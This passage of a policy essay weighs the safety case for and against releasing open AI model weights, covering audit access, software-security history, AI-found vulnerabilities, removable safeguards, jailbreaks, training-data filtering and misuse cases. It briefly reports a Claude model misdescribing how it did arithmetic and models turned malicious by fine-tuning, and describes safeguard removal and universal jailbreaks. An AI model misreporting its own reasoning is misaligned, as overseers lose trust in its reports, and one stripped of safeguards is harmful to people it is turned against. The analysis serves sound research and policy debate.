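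Olmo 3 is easier to check than GLM, but it is much further from the frontier. Its largest version has 32 billion weights, about one-ninetieth as many as Kimi K3, and its pre-training used about 1% of the 10²⁶ operations that trigger California's law. A fully open release at the frontier would be harder for outsiders to reproduce, because few could afford to rerun even a small part of the training.

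### Why having the weights isn't understanding the model

To process a request, a model combines the text with its billions of weights, producing many intermediate values called activations. Anyone with the weights can record them all, but the record is hard to interpret because a single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated ideas.

One common method is to train a second network to break the activations down into a much larger number of "features", each ideally corresponding to one idea. In 2024, OpenAI researchers extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. When they ran the model on activations rebuilt from these features, it performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out a good deal of what GPT-4 was using.

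Other methods trace how features affect one another. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Tracing gave the researchers information they could not have got by asking the model, but they reported that it gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

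These methods are therefore better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a tester finds features that make a model lie about its own mistakes, the developer has a problem to fix. But finding none doesn't show that the model lacks them, because they may be in the part of its computation that the method failed to recover.

### Deep access without a download

Researchers don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights to do this work. In a 2022 paper, Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer keeps control of a model and lets outsiders use it under set conditions. The arrangement can range from an ordinary paid service to a secure room at the developer's office.

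The most permissive version is what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", in which researchers can run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but can't copy the weights. They report that this allows every kind of test in their comparison that needs the weights, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of the model's internal calculations.

A developer can also show researchers its training data, source code and internal test results, known as "outside-the-box access". Someone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM may get only the weights, so a researcher with deep access to a closed model could learn more. For example, the researcher could search the private training data, under supervision, for information about nerve agents without the developer having to publish the data.

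Some audits need less access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that being able to send requests and see the answers is the minimum for an informative audit, and that it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. This is a poor way to look for a hidden trigger, but it may well be enough to check whether a recruitment system ranks otherwise identical applications differently when the name changes, because the output is what matters to the applicant.

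The main weakness of structured access is that the developer can refuse it. In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, outside audits of leading closed models were voluntary and, as far as the public knew, mostly limited to prompting the model and reading its outputs. Embedded evaluators now see much more at Anthropic and OpenAI, but those companies still choose whom to admit. A developer can watch the researchers' tests, exclude a topic, or shut down the model afterwards, which prevents anyone from repeating the work. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep testing them for years without the developer's permission.

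A law could let researchers study a closed model even if its developer objects. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers access to data about systemic risks. Under a similar rule for AI, an official would decide which researchers to approve.

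## The safety argument for open ecosystems

Outside researchers can study a closed model only with permission from its developer or an official. Advocates of open release think AI becomes safer when nobody needs that permission. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July industry letter in defence of open models, makes the strongest version of their case. The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that many teams together will find and repair weaknesses that one company would miss. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

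Much of this argument predates the current models. In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". More than 1,800 people have signed it, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. The claim that defenders need capable models of their own came later. It would have carried less weight in 2023, when AI was not very good at hacking.

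Many signatories of the 2026 letter would profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, said in Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that Chinese models could push prices down. The US government was then considering a ban on those models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. This also applies to Anthropic, a sceptic that sells closed models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they mean a long list of signatures is weak evidence for it.

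The argument has five premises:

1. More examiners find more flaws.
2. Someone fixes the flaws they find.
3. The fixes reach the people who use the system.
4. Defenders gain at least as much from openness as attackers do.
5. Concentrating advanced AI in a few closed companies is itself a hazard.

The safety benefit of finding flaws depends on fixing them and delivering the fixes, because a flaw that someone finds and nobody fixes mainly helps attackers. The hazard of concentration is a separate reason for openness, and could justify it even if these steps worked poorly.

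### When openness helps both sides equally

Open-source programmers often say that any bug is easy to find if enough people inspect the code, but open code helps attackers find bugs as well as defenders. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson (2005) proved that these two effects cancel exactly under ideal conditions. Testers find the easy flaws first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. After *t* hours of testing and repair, further searching finds flaws at a rate of about *K*/*t* per hour, where *K* depends on the initial quality of the code.

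Take *K* = 1 and suppose friendly testers have spent 10,000 hours on an open program. An attacker will then need about 10,000 hours to find a new flaw. Now suppose the code had been closed from the start, and that this makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems, so take λ = 4. The testers' 10,000 hours now achieve only as much as 2,500 hours did before, and more flaws survive. An attacker who had the code would find one in 2,500 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the code either, works at a quarter of the speed, and needs 10,000 hours after all. In symbols, the attacker's rate of success is

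(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*,

and λ has dropped out.

Anderson's model assumes that flaws are numerous and independent, that everyone searches at random, and that someone fixes each flaw on discovery. He did not conclude that open and closed systems are equally secure in practice, and he wanted people to look for what makes one more secure than the other in a particular case.

Publishing code can help attackers more than it helps a company's own testers, who already have it. If those testers spend 10,000 hours on the code, and attackers without access work a quarter as efficiently, an attacker needs 40,000 hours to find a flaw. Publishing the code cuts this to 10,000, so openness has to attract another 30,000 hours of testing by defenders to break even. A popular project may get that easily, but an obscure one may get none.

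| What can break the symmetry | In software | In open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Maintainers correct the faulty lines, and most users want the correction | The developer can publish a better version but can't change the copies people already have |
| Readability | A skilled reader can often follow the code to the fault | Nobody can read a fault off the weights, so examiners mostly experiment |
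| Attention | Popular programs get many examiners, dull components very few | Famous models attract researchers, but their many altered copies mostly don't |
| Timing | A published fix shows attackers what to try on machines without it | A published way round the safeguards keeps working on every old copy |
| Shared flaws | One method of attack may work on many programs | An attack developed on an open model sometimes works on closed ones too |

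Repair is the most important of these. A flaw in software usually endangers the person running it, who therefore wants the fix. Similarly, if researchers find that an open model leaks patients' details, a hospital will gladly install the corrected version. But a model's willingness to write ransomware endangers people other than the user, so an extortionist will keep the version that does what he asks. Openness can therefore improve a model for honest users much as it improves software, but it does far less about deliberate misuse, because the people a fix is meant to stop would have to install it themselves.

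### Heartbleed, xz, AES and Clipper

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. At the end of 2011 a volunteer added a feature to it, and neither he nor his reviewer noticed a missing check. A visitor could send a server a short message, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back whatever was next to it in memory, sometimes passwords or secret keys. The flaw, later called Heartbleed, was in public code for more than two years before a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently in 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Anderson had written years earlier that security depends on how much scrutiny a component actually gets.

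The repair went much better. OpenSSL released a fix on the day it announced the flaw, and most large sites installed it within days. But a scan nearly three years later still found about 200,000 vulnerable machines.

The xz case was an attack on open development. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on xz, a widely used compression tool. Other accounts, probably accomplices, pressed the tool's overworked founder to accept help, and Jia Tan became a maintainer. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden back door that could have given the holder of a secret key control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. He reported the back door in March, when it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

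Freund could trace the back door because the code was publicly available. But openness had also let the attacker in, and part of the malicious code was only in the packaged release, not in the public repository where reviewers would normally look. The discovery also depended a lot on luck, since a faster back door might have gone unnoticed for years.

Open scrutiny has worked best in cryptography. In 1997 the American standards agency NIST invited anyone to submit a cipher to replace its ageing encryption standard. It accepted 15 candidates, and cryptographers spent two years attacking one another's designs. They found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry at the conference where the company presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, now known as AES. More than twenty years later, the best published attack on the full cipher with its shortest key is only about four times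 faster than trying all 2¹²⁸ keys. The examiners were experts who could make their names by breaking a rival's cipher, and nobody depended on the candidates yet, so NIST could drop the weak ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights and hopes for scrutiny afterwards may not attract such motivated experts, and people may already depend on the model by the time anyone finds a flaw.

The usual contrast is the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls with a secret cipher while letting the police recover each chip's key. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, obtained a prototype and found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data that identified the key. A user could try forgeries until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt. When the government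 published the cipher in 1998, outsiders found no practical shortcut for breaking the full version. The agency's excellent cryptographers had designed a strong cipher in secret, but the key-recovery system failed once a single outsider could test a device.

Closed systems can also accumulate flaws that go unnoticed for years. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. Hardly anyone outside the industry examined these processors for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective.

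### AI searches and the shortage of repairs

AI models now often examine open-source code, and they find many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model searched more than 1,000 open-source projects in the months before May. It found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. Of those checked, about 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

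This is good evidence that more examination finds more flaws, but we can infer little from it about open weights, because the flaws were found with a closed model that the public couldn't use. The code didn't have to be open either, because about 50 partner organisations, including Cloudflare, found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, mostly in software they maintained themselves.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, or 6% (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). The count was early, since developers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The security company Tuskira estimated that about 25 flaws were verified each day and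 1.5 were repaired (Help Net Security, *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the figures odd and objects that outsiders can't check them because Anthropic withholds the details.

Owners of private code seem to patch flaws faster than open-source projects do. Anthropic says its commercial customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own software, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, but its explanation is believable.

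Additional reviewers also tend to find the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools were sending his security team the same flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to 70. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January because so many were AI-written junk. The reports then became much better, but Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, expected to publish around 50 curl vulnerabilities in 2026 and warned that some projects could not handle the backlog without more maintainers.

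Someone has to pay for filtering and repair, and a few companies have begun to. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

A finished fix may still take a long time to reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have made in a project's working code but not in the released version that people run. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari) mentions a study in which flaws in third-party components had a half-life of 358 days. If that rate held, about a quarter would remain after two years. Attackers are much faster. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Mythos turned recently disclosed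 flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Firefox is open source and Windows is not, so publishing a fix can help attackers in either case.

Easier searching for flaws could still favour defenders in the long run. But Anderson gives an extreme example in which the attacker has the advantage. A system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one and would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours would remove about 1,000 flaws, but almost certainly not the one the attacker finds.

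Suppose AI makes both sides a thousand times faster. If the defender still searches for a million hours, 37% of the flaws remain and the attacker finds one in under three hours, so faster searching has made things worse. If the defender runs enough agents in parallel to search for ten million hours, only about 45 flaws remain, and the attacker needs about 22,000 hours. But somebody would first have to fix nearly a million flaws, which would take about 1,800 years at 1.5 a day.

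### What safety research has gained

Flaws that researchers find in open weights may never get fixed in the copies people have already downloaded, but developers can use the findings when they train their next models. Some of the most useful safety research of 2025 came about this way.

Early that year, researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code could make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They saw this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion weights. Inside one of these models, they found a pattern of activations associated with the malicious behaviour. Removing the same pattern from versions trained on other kinds of bad advice largely suppressed the behaviour in those versions too. They could not have found or removed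 this pattern through a service that only returns answers.

Anthropic's own researchers used open models from Alibaba and Meta to study traits such as flattery. They identified the activations that go with each trait and used them to predict which training data would strengthen it. In another project, the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had survived. The project published its models, so others can test the result by attacking them.

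These models were all small. The research is a strong reason to have good open models available, but it doesn't show that anyone must release the most capable ones. Some dangers may appear only in frontier models, and researchers would learn more about those dangers from frontier weights than from the weights of small models. Deep access to models running on the developers' computers would serve most of the same purposes if developers granted it widely, but so far they haven't.

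### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why AI researchers should be careful about borrowing conclusions from software security. To judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more, they ask whether each side would have obtained it anyway, whether each can use it, whether a good defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread. By these criteria, publishing software flaws tends to help defenders more, because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out over the internet.

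Disclosing flaws works badly for locks, because they are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are similarly hard to fix. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

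On this account, the people who gain most from a publication are those who can use it but could not have produced it themselves. For model weights, that means people who can run a large model but can't afford to train one, such as a regional hospital's security team or a ransomware gang. A major intelligence agency gains less because it may already have comparable models.

Their paper predates models that can repair code as well as attack it, so the balance may have since moved towards defenders, at least in cybersecurity. The best-known example comes from the July breach of Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruding agents. They first tried closed models through paid services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Fortune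 (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally have taken. This also kept the records, which contained stolen passwords, inside the company.

Better arrangements for closed models would have solved part of this problem. Anthropic already had a programme that lets vetted security professionals work without certain safeguards, and a company that enrolled in advance might have avoided the refusals. It would still have had to send the passwords to another company's computers. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable model ready in-house, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

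GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse the company's requests, which makes it just as useful to a criminal. It refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot adapt that fast. Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

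One breach can't settle whether open ecosystems are safer. The attackers in this case didn't benefit from open weights, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own models. Successful defenders also have good reason to publish what they did, while criminals who use an open model rarely admit it, so the public record may make openness look safer than it is. The premise is plausible for cybersecurity, where finding a flaw is the first step towards either exploiting or repairing it. It is much less plausible where no good defence exists. For example, Shevlane and Dafoe point out that plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker.

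### The hazard of a few closed companies

Customers can suddenly lose access to a closed model. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off its customers' access to Fable 5 after the US government applied export controls to it, and Forlini reports that the government had effectively forced both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. A business that had built its security tools on Fable had to replace it immediately. A downloaded model would have kept working, although a government could still have made using it illegal.

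Suppose 1,000 hospitals use one closed model, and each year there is a 1% chance that the provider fails them all. About once a century, all 1,000 would lose the service at once, and nobody nearby could take their patients. If each hospital instead ran its own copy of an open model, with a separate 1% chance of breaking down each year, the same number would lose the service on average, but it would be about ten every year, and their neighbours could help.

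But the copies are only partly separate, because they share the same weights. If those weights contain a hidden flaw, all 1,000 hospitals have it. The provider of a closed model could fix such a flaw for everyone in an afternoon, while the hospitals would each have to install a new version. Few companies can afford to train a leading open model, so users also depend on a handful of developers who may stop publishing their models.

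Closed weights can also leak. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers put an unreleased model online, as the company's chief executive confirmed. If three laboratories each had a 5% chance a year of losing their best weights, the chance of at least one loss within five years would be 54%. A theft might be worse than a release in one respect, because the thief would have the model while independent researchers and most defenders would not. However, a laboratory that publishes its weights is certain to lose control of them immediately. The risk of theft is mainly a reason to guard weights better and to prepare defences on the assumption that they will eventually leak.

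The signatories of the July letter also worry about concentrated power. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models and accuses them of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Two companies that control most advanced AI can raise prices, refuse customers they dislike and influence the officials who are supposed to regulate them. Open models give customers an alternative and let other people build expertise. They don't reduce Nvidia's dominance of the chip market, which may be one reason Nvidia supports them.

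Concentration among AI providers is a hazard, and open models reduce it whether or not they improve security in other ways. They can do much of this without matching the most capable models. For example, a hospital with a six-month-old open model in reserve can keep working when its provider withdraws a newer one.

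## The safety argument against open weights

A hospital can rely on a downloaded model because nobody can take it away. But nobody can take it away from a ransomware gang either, and critics of open release build their argument on this:

1. A developer cannot reverse a release.
2. Users can remove a model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with their own copies.
4. Some capabilities would do serious harm even if only a few people misused them.
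5. Developers should therefore not release the weights of models with such capabilities.

The conclusion does not apply to most models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper sympathetic to this reasoning, supports keeping advanced AI open wherever people can manage the risks responsibly.

### No recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. By early 2026, according to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

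Developers who try to withdraw published software have little success. The developer of ARTEX, a program that connects AI models to hacking tools, took the code down in October 2026 because people were misusing it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies still circulate, including a commercial edition.

The danger from an open-weight model can fade, however, even though its release is permanent. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as maintainers fix those flaws. Governments can also make a published model harder to use. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since the largest models need many of them. Neither software fixes nor export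 controls help much with biology, where instructions for making a pathogen could stay useful for decades.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can hold them back now and still publish them later. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, although the delay also withholds the model from everyone who would have used it well.

### Removable safeguards

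People have repeatedly removed the safeguards trained into open-weight models, quickly and at little cost. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards. A criminal can therefore download a model whose safeguards have already been removed.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. In SaferAI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 never refused, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking part, according to The Next Web.

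The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The two assessments are compatible, because a model can refuse an openly malicious request and still help anyone who leaves out the motive. CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only what prompting could achieve.

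Closed models also have weak safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This narrows the safety difference between open and closed models but doesn't remove it, because xAI and Google can block a jailbreak for every user once they know about it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

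The main technical reply is to keep a model from learning dangerous material, so that removing its refusals gives users very little dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute, tested this approach on dangerous biology.

The researchers used two filters. A keyword search flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small AI model then checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, they skipped the second filter and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

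The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one kind of biology test. They withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid another safeguard.

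However, the tests behind these results measured knowledge of harmless facts related to bioweapons, not the ability to make one. Some answers could also be guessed by always choosing the longest option, which scored 46% when chance was 25%, so the researchers had to discard many questions. Each retraining attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. A determined group could spend a thousand times as much, and nobody knows whether the filtering would withstand that.

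Models trained on filtered data could still answer from a document someone gave them. A further safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document gains little from the model. That is fair when a single abstract contains the answer, but less convincing if a more capable model could combine a hundred papers into a plan.

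Later work has narrowed the claim. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but not of some narrower topics, and that it has little effect on general habits such as refusing harmful requests. They also doubt that it can remove offensive hacking skills while keeping defensive ones, because both depend on the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, but most documented attacks using language models involve hacking. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic described an alternative for small models, in which training confines knowledge of a subject to particular weights that the developer can then delete.

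### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also test how dangerous a model would be once users removed its safeguards. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger level in both fields. They did slightly better than other open models on some biology tests, but OpenAI did not think the release would substantially advance what open models could do.

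This was a much more relevant test than checking whether the finished model refuses harmful requests. Outside experts reviewed the method, but OpenAI set the danger threshold, ran the test and made the decision. Its researchers also had limited time and the techniques of 2025, while anyone who downloaded the model can keep trying as techniques improve.

Few developers test so thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four kinds of evaluation for the particular risks of open weights, because existing practices are mostly designed for closed models. One family met all four and most met none. Developers therefore released the other 36 without much of the evidence needed to judge whether they are dangerous.

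### Use that nobody can monitor

The clearest documented misuse of open weights is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Offenders prefer them because they run on a personal device, where a service has few opportunities to block or report their activity.

The evidence on hacking is harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a China-linked group used ARTEX in October, mostly with DeepSeek, to target more than 200 organisations in less than a fortnight. CrowdStrike confirmed that the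 hackers had been active inside nine of them. A person directed the work throughout. If the group paid for DeepSeek's online service instead of running its own copy, DeepSeek could have cut it off. The case would then be evidence about cheap AI more than about open weights.

Monitoring a closed model doesn't reliably stop hackers, either. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED, describes four groups that ran attacks between May and August, mostly using versions of Claude, a closed model. One group compromised at least 15 organisations. CrowdStrike could study all four because the groups had left their AI systems exposed on the web.

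Even imperfect monitoring helps, because it gets repeated chances to detect misuse. Suppose a closed developer has a 30% chance of noticing a hacking group in any month. The group then has a 0.7⁶, or 12%, chance of going unnoticed for six months. It can open new accounts after a ban, but that takes time and leaves more traces. A group that runs its own copy of an open model avoids detection by the developer. It is also less likely to appear in reports like CrowdStrike's if it keeps its computers private, so known cases probably understate the misuse of open models.

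### How much harm a few people could do

Most crimes that AI makes easier are bad but limited, so the case for withholding weights is strongest for capabilities that would let a few people kill thousands. Dario Amodei, in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon. Vaccines and other defences would take years, even with an effort like the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines.

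*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a case against restricting open weights before an attack occurs. Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are very bad at it, and that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of incidents killed nobody. He argues that AI would make such people twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An early attack that killed two people would alarm governments, which would ban open weights long before anyone could destroy a town. He expects hacking to produce a similar warning.

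Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of his argument, which is that attacks are rare and AI improves fast. Suppose someone attempts an attack once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. There is about a 61% chance that nobody attempts an attack during that year, so there is no warning. He thinks attempts would become more frequent as they became easier, which would lower this figure.

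His argument also depends on the reaction coming in time. If the model used in the first small attack is already public, a ban can stop the next release but cannot recall that model, and others may learn to use it better. I find his argument persuasive for hacking, where people can repair systems after a bad month of attacks, but much less persuasive for engineered diseases.

### Four to seven months

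If open models will eventually match today's closed ones, defenders need to know how long they have. Britain's AI Security Institute measured this for hacking in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested each model on 70 short tasks and on practice networks where the model had to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours.

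On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the practice networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI has less confidence in its results on the networks than on the short tasks because it has fewer networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company. It also notes that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February, but GLM-5.2 scored 21 on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57. Axios' *China's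 new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep were more impressed, finding GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

A lag of four to seven months between closed and open models gives defenders little time. If flaws in third-party components continue to have a half-life of 358 days, between two-thirds and four-fifths of those known when a closed model appeared would still be unfixed when an open model matched it.

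Open models also make long attacks cheaper. AISI estimates that a hacking run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One of the intrusions with ARTEX used roughly 1.4 billion tokens, which at AISI's rates would cost about $1,200 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai worked with vetted security partners before publishing the model. Those partners could fix some of their own software in that time, but most other organisations got almost no extra time.

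### The most optimistic developer

Suppose 20 developers have each trained a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can arise whenever any member of a group can act alone and the effects fall on everyone, even if no member is reckless or selfish. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic member, who has probably overestimated the benefits, much as the winner of an auction has probably overestimated the value of the prize.

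Physicists faced this problem in early 1939. Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that would show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published in April. Within days, German scientists had told their government that a bomb might be possible.

AI developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and use similar tests. Suppose nine in ten dangerous models are easy to recognise, and each developer has a 1% chance of misjudging one of these but a 41% chance of misjudging one of the rest. Each developer's average error rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 releases a dangerous model falls to about 26%. If all 20 always reached the same verdict, that chance would be 5%. Shared judgment reduces the curse, but when a shared test is wrong, nearly every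 developer may release the model at once.

One release can also change what other developers consider acceptable. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek's new policy compares each model with the best ones already available. A model less capable than the strongest open-weight model goes into the lowest risk tier, where it needs only the ordinary safety assessment. If another company wrongly released a dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could drop into that tier even though it was no safer than before. The comparison makes sense for a single developer, since withholding the weaker model would protect few people, but it can lead to further dangerous releases after one company's mistake.

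Governments can make many developers more cautious at once. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by late November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and Alibaba had kept the weights of its latest flagship private. This weakens the objection that restraint by one developer is pointless because somebody else will always publish, though a developer outside China might still do so.

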